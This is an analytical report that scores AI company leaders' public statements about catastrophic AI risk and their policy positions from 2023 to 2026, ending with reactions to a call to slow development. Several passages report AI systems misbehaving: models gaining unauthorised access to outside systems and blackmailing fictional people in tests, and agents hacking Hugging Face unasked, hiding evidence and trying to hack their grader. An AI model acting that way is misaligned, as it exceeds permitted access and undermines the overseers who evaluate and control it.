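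- **2: supports laws that require disclosure.** Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to be more open about safety.
- **3: supports laws that could block a model.** Sam Altman asked senators in 2023 for federal licensing and outside audits.
- **4: supports slowing or stopping development.** Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

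Altman's statements show why a combined score would mislead. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", which lowered his policy score from 3 to 0. Later that year OpenAI still described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". A combined score would suggest that the company had become less worried, but the clear change was in the policies it would accept.

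The notes should record any conditions on a company's position and any indirect lobbying. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that each wanted rivals in several countries to stop at the same time. These statements score a 4, with that large condition recorded in the notes. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026, although its co-founder Greg Brockman had already helped to found Leading the Future, a political group that aims to fight "burdensome regulation". OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups. The company's endorsement and Brockman's politics should appear on separate lines.

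It also matters whom a proposed rule would bind. Anthropic (2026) suggested legal obligations for developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. Those thresholds would cover Anthropic and spare small start-ups, so the proposal looks less like regulatory capture than a rule binding every developer would. It could still hurt a large rival trying to catch up.

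### How the AI Safety Index rates the companies

The Future of Life Institute has already collected much of the evidence. Its July 2026 edition covers nine developers and includes an indicator called "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", which covers whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and communicate about them proactively and with evidence. The rating depends on how often, how specifically and how prominently they do so. The institute's staff gathered public statements up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then reviewed the evidence, although not all of them graded every part.

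The experts gave each company one grade for information sharing, which covers this indicator and nine others, and each expert decided how to weight them. The descriptions in the table are therefore more useful than the grades.

| Company | Communication about extreme risks | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the most consistent and proactive, though its own safety commitments have weakened | B+ |
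| OpenAI | Sometimes discusses them; Altman has become slightly more optimistic | B- |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders discuss them regularly, Google's do not | B- |
| Meta | Historically muted, with more emphasis since a change of AI leadership in 2025 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Leaders are engaging more, official communications are not | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Neither the company nor its leaders say much | D |
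| xAI | Musk has long raised concerns, the company itself does not | D |
| DeepSeek | Researchers and policy staff engage a little more than before | D- |
| Mistral | Official communications rarely mention them and leaders dismiss them | D- |

Musk has warned of extinction for longer than almost anyone in the industry, yet xAI gets a D. The grade also depends on things like whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, so a low grade doesn't mean the company dismisses the risk of catastrophe.

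For testing the hype hypothesis, the Index's biggest gap is that it leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, whose statements are among the most useful for telling the explanations apart. The institute also applies its definition loosely. It counts Amodei's and Musk's predictions about jobs, and it credits Meta for its new safety framework even though the indicator is supposed to exclude such frameworks.

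The institute has a stake as well. It campaigns for strict regulation of AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, complained in The American Bazaar that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". Another of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own superintelligence statement, which Zhang signed. The reviewers have no declared conflicts of interest, but one of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the institute counts signatures on that statement as evidence of openness. These interests don't make the quotations wrong, and most of the quotations come with links, so a sceptic can ignore the grades and rescore them.

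### What companies tell investors

Companies have to be more careful in securities filings than executives do in interviews, because investors can sue over false statements and important omissions. This makes the warnings to investors in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a good test case. An American company files this form before it first sells shares to the public. The October version is preliminary, so a scorer should note its date.

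Nolan quotes Anthropic telling investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledging that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also warned that autonomous systems could cause harm at scale without human intervention, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage. Taken at face value, this statement scores a 4 and is marked as a legally required disclosure.

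A score of 4 for a statement in a list of risk factors counts for less than a 4 for one in an essay. Shareholders may sue if a company omits a risk and the harm then happens, but few people object if it lists a risk that never materialises. Companies therefore overstate risks of every kind. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in a 335-page filing, ranging from trouble keeping key staff to AI that goes rogue.

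The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company more reason to be accurate in some statements than in others. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). A court could check whether this happened, but not whether AI might one day threaten humanity, and no lawsuit could follow if AI killed everyone.

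The filing is also not independent of what Anthropic's leaders had already said. Amodei had publicly estimated the chance of catastrophe, so the company's lawyers could hardly leave the subject out. Filings can understate risk as well as overstate it, since they are also meant to sell shares. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only in the passive voice and treats most problems of controlling its models as ordinary ones.

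Comparing filings is the best way to separate conviction from legal caution. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also include risk factors in their annual reports, and they have the same reason to list every conceivable risk. A scorer should take each company's latest report, score every passage about AI from 0 to 4, and note whether the harm falls on the company, through fines or lost customers, or on humanity. If the three reports also discuss loss of control, Anthropic's language is probably legal habit. If they list many dangers from AI but go no further than misuse, caution alone can't explain the difference. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Anthropic is selling shares for the first time.

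The number of words a company writes about risk is a poor measure of how much it fears AI. Mills found 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's, but Meta's figure comes from its own first share sale in 2012, long before it trained large language models. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words. Mills also writes that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes when first selling shares. That claim is more relevant, although few earlier companies were selling anything comparable.

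### Mistakes that change the score

Scorers should keep the surrounding passage with each quotation, because it is easy to pick a quotation that supports the score one wants. In the 2024 interview in which Zuckerberg played down deception by AI, he also said that he stayed up at night worrying about an untrustworthy government or company getting hold of a very powerful system. Someone who quotes only the first remark could give him a 0, but the interview as a whole supports a 2.

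Scoring a company by one speaker causes a similar problem. xAI gets a 4 based on Musk's statements and a 1 based on its official communications. Both scores are accurate, and the difference is informative because a company that used fear to sell its products would presumably do so in its official communications.

Old statements can also be mistaken for current ones. The Future of Life Institute still used LeCun's views as evidence about Meta in its winter 2025 edition, then removed his statement from the next edition because he had left the company. The newer edition dates Hassabis's comparison of AI risk with climate change to 2024, but the Guardian article it links to is from October 2023. An error of a few months can matter when checking whether a leader spoke before or after a commercial change.

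### Checking that two scorers agree

If the rules are clear, two people who apply them separately should give mostly the same scores. Suppose they score 50 statements, with these invented results:

| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | B gives 4 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 0** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **A gives 1** | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| **A gives 2** | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
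| **A gives 3** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| **A gives 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total for B** | 7 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 50 |

They agree on the 38 statements along the diagonal, or 76%. Some of that would happen by luck. A gives a 1 to 14 of the 50 statements and B to 15, so if they handed out scores at random in those proportions, both would give a 1 to the same statement 8.4% of the time (14/50 × 15/50). Doing the same for the other scores and adding everything up gives 21.4%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

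kappa = (0.760 − 0.214) / (1 − 0.214) ≈ 0.69

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often accept values above about 0.6, though that is only a convention. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 0 and 4. Weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, is about 0.83 here because A and B never differ by more than a point.

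The table also shows that the rule separating a 3 from a 4 needs clarifying, since A gave a 4 to three statements that B scored as 3. Anthropic's phrase about "existential risks" could easily cause such a split if one scorer thinks it refers to extinction and the other requires the word "extinction." They should agree to count the phrase as a 4 and then test the rule on new statements, because rescoring the old ones would mostly test their memory.

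Two scorers can also agree because they share a prejudice. Removing the names of speakers and companies from the quotations helps, as does choosing one scorer who believes the hype hypothesis and one who doesn't. Some speakers, especially Musk, will still be recognisable.

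## What the companies said before September 2026

The record can conveniently start on 30 May 2023, when the leaders of several rival AI companies signed the same sentence. Because they all endorsed identical words, nobody's score for that statement depends on which quotation a scorer found.

### The extinction statement

The sentence comes from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center is a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. Combining its list with the one kept by the Future of Life Institute gives these names:

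| Company | Leaders who signed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president), co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman (chief executive), Ilya Sutskever (then chief scientist), Mira Murati (then chief technology officer), co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (chief executive), Shane Legg (co-founder), Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer) |
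| Google | James Manyika (senior vice-president), Marian Rogers Croak (vice-president) |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott (chief technology officer), Eric Horvitz (chief scientific officer) |
| xAI | Co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu |
| Meta | None |

Signing committed a person to very little. The statement gives no probability and proposes no particular law, so someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. A signature scores a 4 because the statement mentions extinction, but we can't tell from it how worried the signatory was.

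If talk of extinction sells AI, signing the extinction statement was free publicity alongside Turing Award winners, so the missing names are more interesting than the signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta had signed. It mentions executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Amazon or Nvidia. A missing name is weaker evidence than a public refusal, since the center may never have asked some of these people.

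Two companies were also divided internally. At Microsoft, Scott and Horvitz signed but Satya Nadella, the chief executive, did not. At Google, Manyika and Croak signed without Sundar Pichai. Under the scoring rules, Horvitz counts towards Microsoft's position because he is its chief scientist, while Scott goes in the separate column for other staff. Classifying Microsoft as "dismisses" for 2023 would therefore leave out the signatures of Horvitz and Scott.

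### Anthropic

Two months after signing, Amodei told the US Senate that AI could help people create bioweapons within two to three years. That statement alone would score a 2 because it concerns misuse. His best-known work of 2024 is "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay about how AI could make the world better. A scorer following the rule to read each chief executive's longest essay of the year would therefore probably give him a lower score for 2024 than for any other year. He returned to warnings in 2025. The Future of Life Institute quotes him saying that Anthropic worried mostly about misuse and AI autonomy that could threaten "the lives of millions of people", and he also gave his 25% estimate that year.

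"The Adolescence of Technology", which Amodei published in January 2026, goes much further. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027. He thinks that equally numerous and capable AI systems in a data centre would have a good chance of taking over the world if they chose to, so the important question is whether they would. Amodei thinks training produces odd behaviour that nobody intended, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that in a capable enough system it could threaten humanity. He rejects the answer that companies will train models to obey, because models have already deceived and blackmailed fictional people in tests. He also rejects the argument that training must produce systems that seek power, which he considers too neat. He still thinks the odds are good if people act decisively.

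Amodei's warnings are a clear 4. According to Axios, he worries most about biology and sees a serious risk of an attack with millions of casualties. He also lists AI companies themselves as a danger, since they could use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of users. He thinks the trillions of dollars at stake will make it very hard to restrain the technology.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called Amodei's essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy. He points out that Anthropic's safety work has made its models more reliable and easier to control, which businesses like, and that Amodei repeatedly mentions the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for Claude, which sets Claude apart from competing models. Kahn doesn't think Amodei is insincere, and notes that he has had these concerns for years. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate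 Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes the same point about several company leaders.

If the essay were anonymous, I would say it fits brand differentiation much better than advertising for AI in general.

In his essay, Amodei tells the public to be suspicious of AI companies. Someone advertising the whole industry would be unlikely to say that, though a company that wants to look like the responsible one might. The essay doesn't fully fit that explanation either, because Amodei admits that Claude misbehaved in tests much as its rivals did.

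Amodei's policy demands changed more than his level of alarm. In January he still called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, and Anthropic had mostly supported laws that require disclosure, a 2 on the policy scale. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for a regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers:

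- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could then block a model that failed, which raises the policy score to 3. Amodei says he was more cautious earlier because rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers, and that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities have since made the danger clear. He thinks AI may one day be "a threat to humanity", like nuclear material, and need stricter rules, but he does not ask for them yet.

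In the same essay he rejects the idea, which he says is popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". He argues that people are worried because the risks are real, and he considers it his duty to be open about them. A sincere person would write this, but so would a company promoting itself as honest, so the passage does little to show which explanation is right.

In his other reply that month, Amodei told Bloomberg that three-second clips on social media had made people think his warnings were a marketing stunt, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). When he added that "no doom is coming", he was talking about jobs, and he went on to say that he was as concerned as before. Without that context, the quotation would look like a 0. The best-known argument of 2026 about doom marketing was thus largely about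 unemployment, which the scale leaves out. The newspaper also states that Amodei had called for a freeze on AI development, but in his June essay he proposes testing and does not call for a freeze.

Anthropic's July commercial is better evidence for the critics than anything Amodei wrote. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes the ad opening on a burning house and then showing surveillance footage of a crowd. A voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the ad cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions", and Anthropic said in its announcement that addressing such questions was its job. The company aired the ad during a World Cup quarterfinal, when most viewers were not investors or legislators.

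Serazio found nothing like this commercial among the cheerful AI commercials he studied. In it, a company used fear of AI to promote itself, as brand differentiation predicts. Nobody in the commercial mentions extinction, so a scorer could defend either a 3 or a 4. The mockery it attracted suggests that such advertising is risky. Also, one commercial in July 2026 can't explain why Amodei was signing statements in 2023.

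### OpenAI

At the start of the period, Altman sounded at least as worried as Amodei. In January 2023 he told an audience of venture capitalists that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us", and that the good case was so good that describing it made him sound crazy (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI wrote in early 2023 that it would act as if the risks were "existential", and in another post it proposed an international agency to concentrate on reducing existential risk. Altman and OpenAI both score a 4 for 2023.

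Altman's audience in January fits the idea that the warnings are meant for investors. But OpenAI has needed far more money since then, and his tone softened from late 2023 onwards, when that idea would have predicted stronger warnings. In a 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", he expected living through the arrival of superhuman AI to feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly. He still expressed the older worries when interviewers pressed him. Fortune (2025) reports that when the podcaster Theo Von went through his fears about AI that July, Altman agreed with almost all of them and called aligning AI with human values an urgent, unsolved problem, but then offered a hopeful view.

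The company's documents changed less. The November 2025 update that called the risks "potentially catastrophic" also said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. It suggested that research might help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. The company therefore scores a 3, and arguably Altman does too, although his score depends mainly on what he said when asked.

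By 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly worried about how the industry sounded. In April, when industry leaders were facing personal attacks, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI, Fortune reported. Fear of violence is a reason to tone down warnings, whether or not a company believes them or benefits commercially from them. Altman also accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" that year, and when he saw the cemetery commercial he wrote that he "thought this was satire". *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that later in July he presented AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states.

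Altman had signed the extinction statement and was now accusing another signatory of selling fear. He didn't deny the danger in these remarks, and OpenAI was still publishing plans for containing rogue AI systems, so a 0 would be wrong. A 1 is about right for what he chose to emphasise, though the score is uncertain because a joke about a rival's commercial is poor evidence of what he believes about extinction.

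### Google and xAI

Hassabis signed the statement and argued in October 2023 that the world had responded too slowly to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI. In 2025 he expected human-level AI within a handful of years. He said he was very worried about AI systems that deceive people, called deception "incredibly dangerous", and wanted government security institutes to investigate it. This scores a 3 because overseers may not be able to control a system that can deceive them. Legg said in April 2025 that AI could and should be regulated, which counts only toward the policy score. DeepMind's safety framework, which it revised twice that year, also covers "rogue AI".

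Pichai told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out". A score of 1 is fairer than 0 because he wasn't discussing catastrophe, although a strict reading of the remark ranks catastrophe below being late to the market. Four months later, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about the chance of doom, Pichai replied that the underlying risk was quite high but that he trusted humanity to rise to the occasion. That answer deserves at least a 3, though Pichai gave it only because Fridman raised the subject.

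Musk raises the risk of AI catastrophe himself. According to the Future of Life Institute's record, he told senators in September 2023 that there was some chance, "above zero", that AI would kill everyone. At a Saudi summit in October 2024, while xAI was raising money, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. In November 2025 he said that in the long run AI, not humans, would be in charge. This was more a forecast than a warning, but it gets a 3 because it describes a permanent loss of human control.

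The Saudi remark fits the investor version of the hype hypothesis. But Musk has said similar things to senators and jurors, who were not buying shares, and xAI's own communications hardly mention the subject.

### Meta

Yann LeCun called warnings that AI threatened humanity "ridiculous" in 2023 and "complete B.S." in 2024, both scores of 0. TechSpot explains that he dismissed them because he thought language models lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and any understanding of the physical world, and that their fluency fools people into thinking they are intelligent. He didn't rule out human-level AI, but he thought language models would never reach it. Someone could accept all these claims about the models of the time and still worry about later systems.

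Nick Clegg compared the debate to a "moral panic". The Future of Life Institute dates the remark to 2024, but the article it links to is about the AI summit Britain held in November 2023. The remark therefore belongs with the first year's scores, in the column for other staff.

Mark Zuckerberg was milder than either of them. In 2024 he took bioweapons seriously, which gives him a 2, and said Meta concentrated on the risks it could see at the time. His fear of an untrustworthy actor controlling a very powerful system supports Meta's practice of publishing its models, though that doesn't make it insincere. LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, scored 0 that same year, so quoting him as the voice of Meta overstates how dismissive the company was. Meta began to emphasize extreme risks more after its AI leadership changed in 2025 and LeCun then left.

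### Nvidia and Amazon

Jensen Huang's remarks are hard to score because he mostly attacks other people's motives and their predictions about work. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and complained that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. The News International reports that a year later he called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", accused chief executives who make such claims of having a "God complex", and said they were making it harder for the industry to hire.

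None of those quotations denies that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a strict scorer would give Huang a 1. His contempt for apocalyptic talk in general makes a 0 reasonable too. Neither score counts as a warning, so both conflict with the advertising version, which predicts that Nvidia will warn. Huang's complaint about hiring is also some evidence that the head of the largest AI chip company thinks fear hurts the business, at least fear about jobs.

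Amazon said even less. Lovely's 2024 review put its leaders among those who dismissed the danger or discussed only AI's benefits. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in a long memo about AI that the technology would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce. The memo was an obvious place to mention wider dangers and he didn't, so he gets a 1. That score rests on little evidence, and one interview could change it.

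### Microsoft

In February 2023, Nadella told CBS that AI was leading to "utopia", and suggested that if it ever became dangerous, it would be because people had let that happen. In May, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Responds To Concerns About AI* (Semuels, 2023) reported that he thought the benefits far outweighed the potential social consequences.

Nadella's most quoted remark came in June 2023. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4 helped Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella live a childhood dream*, he was asked about Altman's belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Nadella answered that he cared more about spreading the benefits, and that he was haunted by how late the industrial revolution had reached the places where he grew up. He said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, even quickly, because it would mean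 abundance for eight billion people. The remark scores 0 if he meant that AGI is safe, and 1 if he was only changing the subject. A 0 with a question mark seems fair, though it contrasts with Horvitz's 4 from a few weeks earlier.

Nadella's later statements avoid the subject of catastrophe. At the end of 2023, while others debated whether AI might escape human control, he talked to NPR about how the technology had become part of ordinary life, according to the public radio station WFDD. In early 2025, Windows Central reported, he dismissed claims to have reached AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Talking down AI's power is odd for a big seller of the technology if exaggerating that power is what drives sales.

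Microsoft's Satya Nadella began to warn about AI in June 2026, but his concern was economic. IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* describes an essay, posted on 14 June, in which he feared that companies in every industry would lose their value to "a few models that eat everything they see". He wrote that there was no "societal permission" for that. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* adds that he compared the likely backlash with the anger that followed globalisation. *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (Revell, 2026) reports that he thought the public would not tolerate talk of eliminating jobs.

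These warnings suit Microsoft, which sells tools for using many different models and so has good reason to say that a few models should not dominate. They show that a self-interested warning need not be about catastrophe, since they score a 1 for involving neither deaths nor a loss of control.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was closer to the warning side. He had signed the extinction statement as chief executive of Inflection AI. In November 2025 he announced that Microsoft would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays within limits and under human control. The phrase is partly branding, like Anthropic's hard questions, but it also makes little sense unless the alternative is AI that people might fail to control. It therefore gets a 3, though the score is uncertain because he was presenting a product plan.

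### Mistral and the Chinese developers

The French company Mistral is the clearest case of dismissal outside the United States. The AI Safety Index's description of Mistral's leaders suggests a score of 0, but a scorer would want a dated quotation before relying on it.

At Z.ai, Zhang Peng's signature on the 2025 call to ban superintelligence scores a 4, and both he and the chief scientist, Tang Jie, have acknowledged a need to prepare for existential risks. Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, gave a pessimistic speech at a state-backed conference in November 2025. He warned that AI would free people from work entirely and shake society "to its core", a danger that the scale excludes.

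### The scores

In the table, a question mark means the evidence is thin or another score would be defensible, and a dash means no statement from the period is clear enough to score. The table's most serious weakness is its gaps for 2024. They make Altman's change look more sudden than it probably was, and readers can only infer Hassabis's position from the years before and after.

If the doubtful scores changed by a point, Huang, Jassy and Nadella still would not count as warning of catastrophe. The change could matter a good deal for Altman, whose apparent fall from 4 to 1 depends on treating what he emphasised in 2026 as his position.

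| Company and speaker | May–Dec 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Aug 2026 | Change or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Amodei | 4 | 3? | 4 | 4 | Main essay of 2024 was about benefits; policy score rose in 2026 |
| OpenAI: Altman | 4 | – | 3? | 1? | Softer over time; still admits fears when asked |
| OpenAI: documents | 4 | – | 3 | 3 | From "existential" to "potentially catastrophic" |
| Google DeepMind: Hassabis | 4 | – | 3 | 3? | Said in 2026 that he would support a pause |
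| Google: Pichai | – | – | 1 | 1 | One podcast answer in 2025 merits at least a 3 |
| xAI: Musk | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Little change |
| xAI: documents | – | – | 1 | 1 | Far below Musk |
| Meta: Zuckerberg | – | 2 | – | – | Did not sign in 2023 |
| Meta: LeCun | 0 | 0 | 0? | Left | His score no longer applies to Meta |
| Microsoft: Nadella | 0? | – | 1 | 1 | Economic warnings from June 2026 |
| Microsoft: Horvitz | 4 | – | – | – | Rests on one signature |
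| Microsoft: Suleyman | – | – | 3? | – | Signed in 2023 while at Inflection AI |
| Nvidia: Huang | – | 1? | 0? | 0? | Direct quotations concern jobs and motives |
| Amazon: Jassy | – | 1? | 1? | – | Very little evidence |
| Mistral: leaders | – | – | – | 0? | Rests on the AI Safety Index |
| Z.ai: Zhang | – | – | 4 | – | Company communications score 1 |
| DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng | – | – | 1? | 1? | Rarely speaks in public |
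| Alibaba Cloud: leaders | – | – | 1 | 1 | Little change |

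## How the companies answered the September 2026 call to slow down

The statements scored so far were answers to different questions, sometimes given years apart. The September 2026 episode removes more confounds than any other in the record. Within nine days, leaders of most of the big AI companies answered the same question, whether the companies building the most powerful models should slow down together. They had all heard about the same security incident and were dealing with the same president, so timing and the state of the technology can't explain why their answers differed.

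This is still an imperfect experiment. Dario Amodei asked the question, so Anthropic's answer was known in advance, and people who replied later could read their rivals' answers. The question was also about policy, so keeping the danger and policy scores separate matters more here than anywhere else.

### From a break-in to an essay

In July 2026, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Microsoft AI CEO Agrees* (Duprey, 2026) reports that they then tried to hide the evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the group tried to hack the "grader" evaluating it.

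Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But the agents had shown some tendency to undermine human oversight, and it is unclear how soon similar agents will be able to do so.

In the second week of September, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" by developing superintelligent AI. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the warning built momentum for regulation. The warning also came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was about to file for its share sale.

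Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported it the same day. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that since about the summer, AI has been helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress has become drastically faster. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The period he named ends in September 2027, so his warning is easier to check than most from chief executives.

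Amodei proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside experts, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Banks already accept something similar from regulators.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
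3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. The other steps depend on what other companies and countries do. Amodei insists that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in informative ways, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be worth having.

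He argues for slowing down because of the risk of losing control of AI, which scores a 3 for danger. The proposal scores a 4 for policy, and the notes include the condition about rivals.

### The leaders who agreed

Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the proposal, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). ANI's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis also backed slowing down. All three get a 4 for policy. None gets a danger score for this reply, because agreeing to slow down doesn't show how bad they think not slowing down would be.

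Altman's agreement is the hardest to interpret. He had previously argued that regulation would hinder AI companies, and OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so he had an unusually good reason to look responsible. On 29 September he told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. He said the company needed to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". Someone who expected a catastrophe would probably worry less about public anxiety. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the interview, which was a greater sacrifice for the company than giving the interview.

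Google's two scores remain separate because Hassabis backed the slowdown, while Sundar Pichai's only recorded response was to sign the White House pledge at the end of the month.

Microsoft's leaders were more supportive than their earlier record suggested, though they didn't fully endorse Amodei's plan. Satya Nadella said on 13 September that advanced AI must remain under human control. In the same statement, he called for broader access to AI and for businesses to have more control over the models they use (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). ANI reported that he also supported embedded evaluators. He reportedly favoured deliberate pacing too, but that commits a company to very little unless the pace is specified. Nadella gets a 3 for danger and a 1 for policy, both with question marks. The policy score would rise to 4 if he meant Microsoft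 would accept limits on its own speed.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was blunter. Duprey reports that on 14 September he told Reuters the Hugging Face incident was "a warning shot" and the labs should now coordinate to make sure they had control of the technology. His remarks rate a clear 3 for danger. He published a draft code of conduct for Microsoft's models the same day.

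### The leaders who refused

Mark Zuckerberg answered on 15 September in a post on X that named no other company. He wrote that labs already have a strong incentive to make their models behave, because people won't want to use agents that don't do what they ask. Labs also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, ABC News reported. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

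Zuckerberg's argument works well for faults that customers notice. If a shopping agent buys the wrong things, its maker will lose business. But in the Hugging Face incident, the victim wasn't the customer. Liability is supposed to deal with harm to outsiders, but courts award damages only after the harm is done. That is little help if the damage is larger than the company can pay or leaves nobody to sue. Zuckerberg's jibe about waiting for others is fair about two of Anthropic's three steps, but the company took the first one alone.

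Zuckerberg didn't deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. He wrote that serving people was a safer use of computing power than racing towards recursive self-improvement, which is close to the first of Amodei's worries. But he passed up an obvious chance to discuss catastrophe, so he scores a 1 for danger. He also scores a 1 for policy because he prefers voluntary measures.

Jensen Huang spoke the same day at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown. He went further in a CBS interview on 20 September. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He called the warnings irresponsible and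 unscientific, and said the people issuing them must have ulterior reasons, though he didn't know what these were.

Huang was answering a question about extinction and dismissed the whole idea as a "doomsday narrative", so a 0 describes his position better than a 1, as it does on policy. A lenient scorer could argue for a 1 because his 0%, taken literally, covers only one year, or because he also called concerns about AI safety legitimate.

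He offered one specific clue about the alleged motives: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He may have meant antitrust law, which restricts what competitors can agree among themselves. If so, he had a point, since Amodei openly says that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic wants permission to coordinate.

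Amazon can't be scored. Jeff Bezos, its founder, attended the White House lunch later that month, but attending a lunch isn't an answer.

| Speaker | Date of reply | Danger | Policy | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
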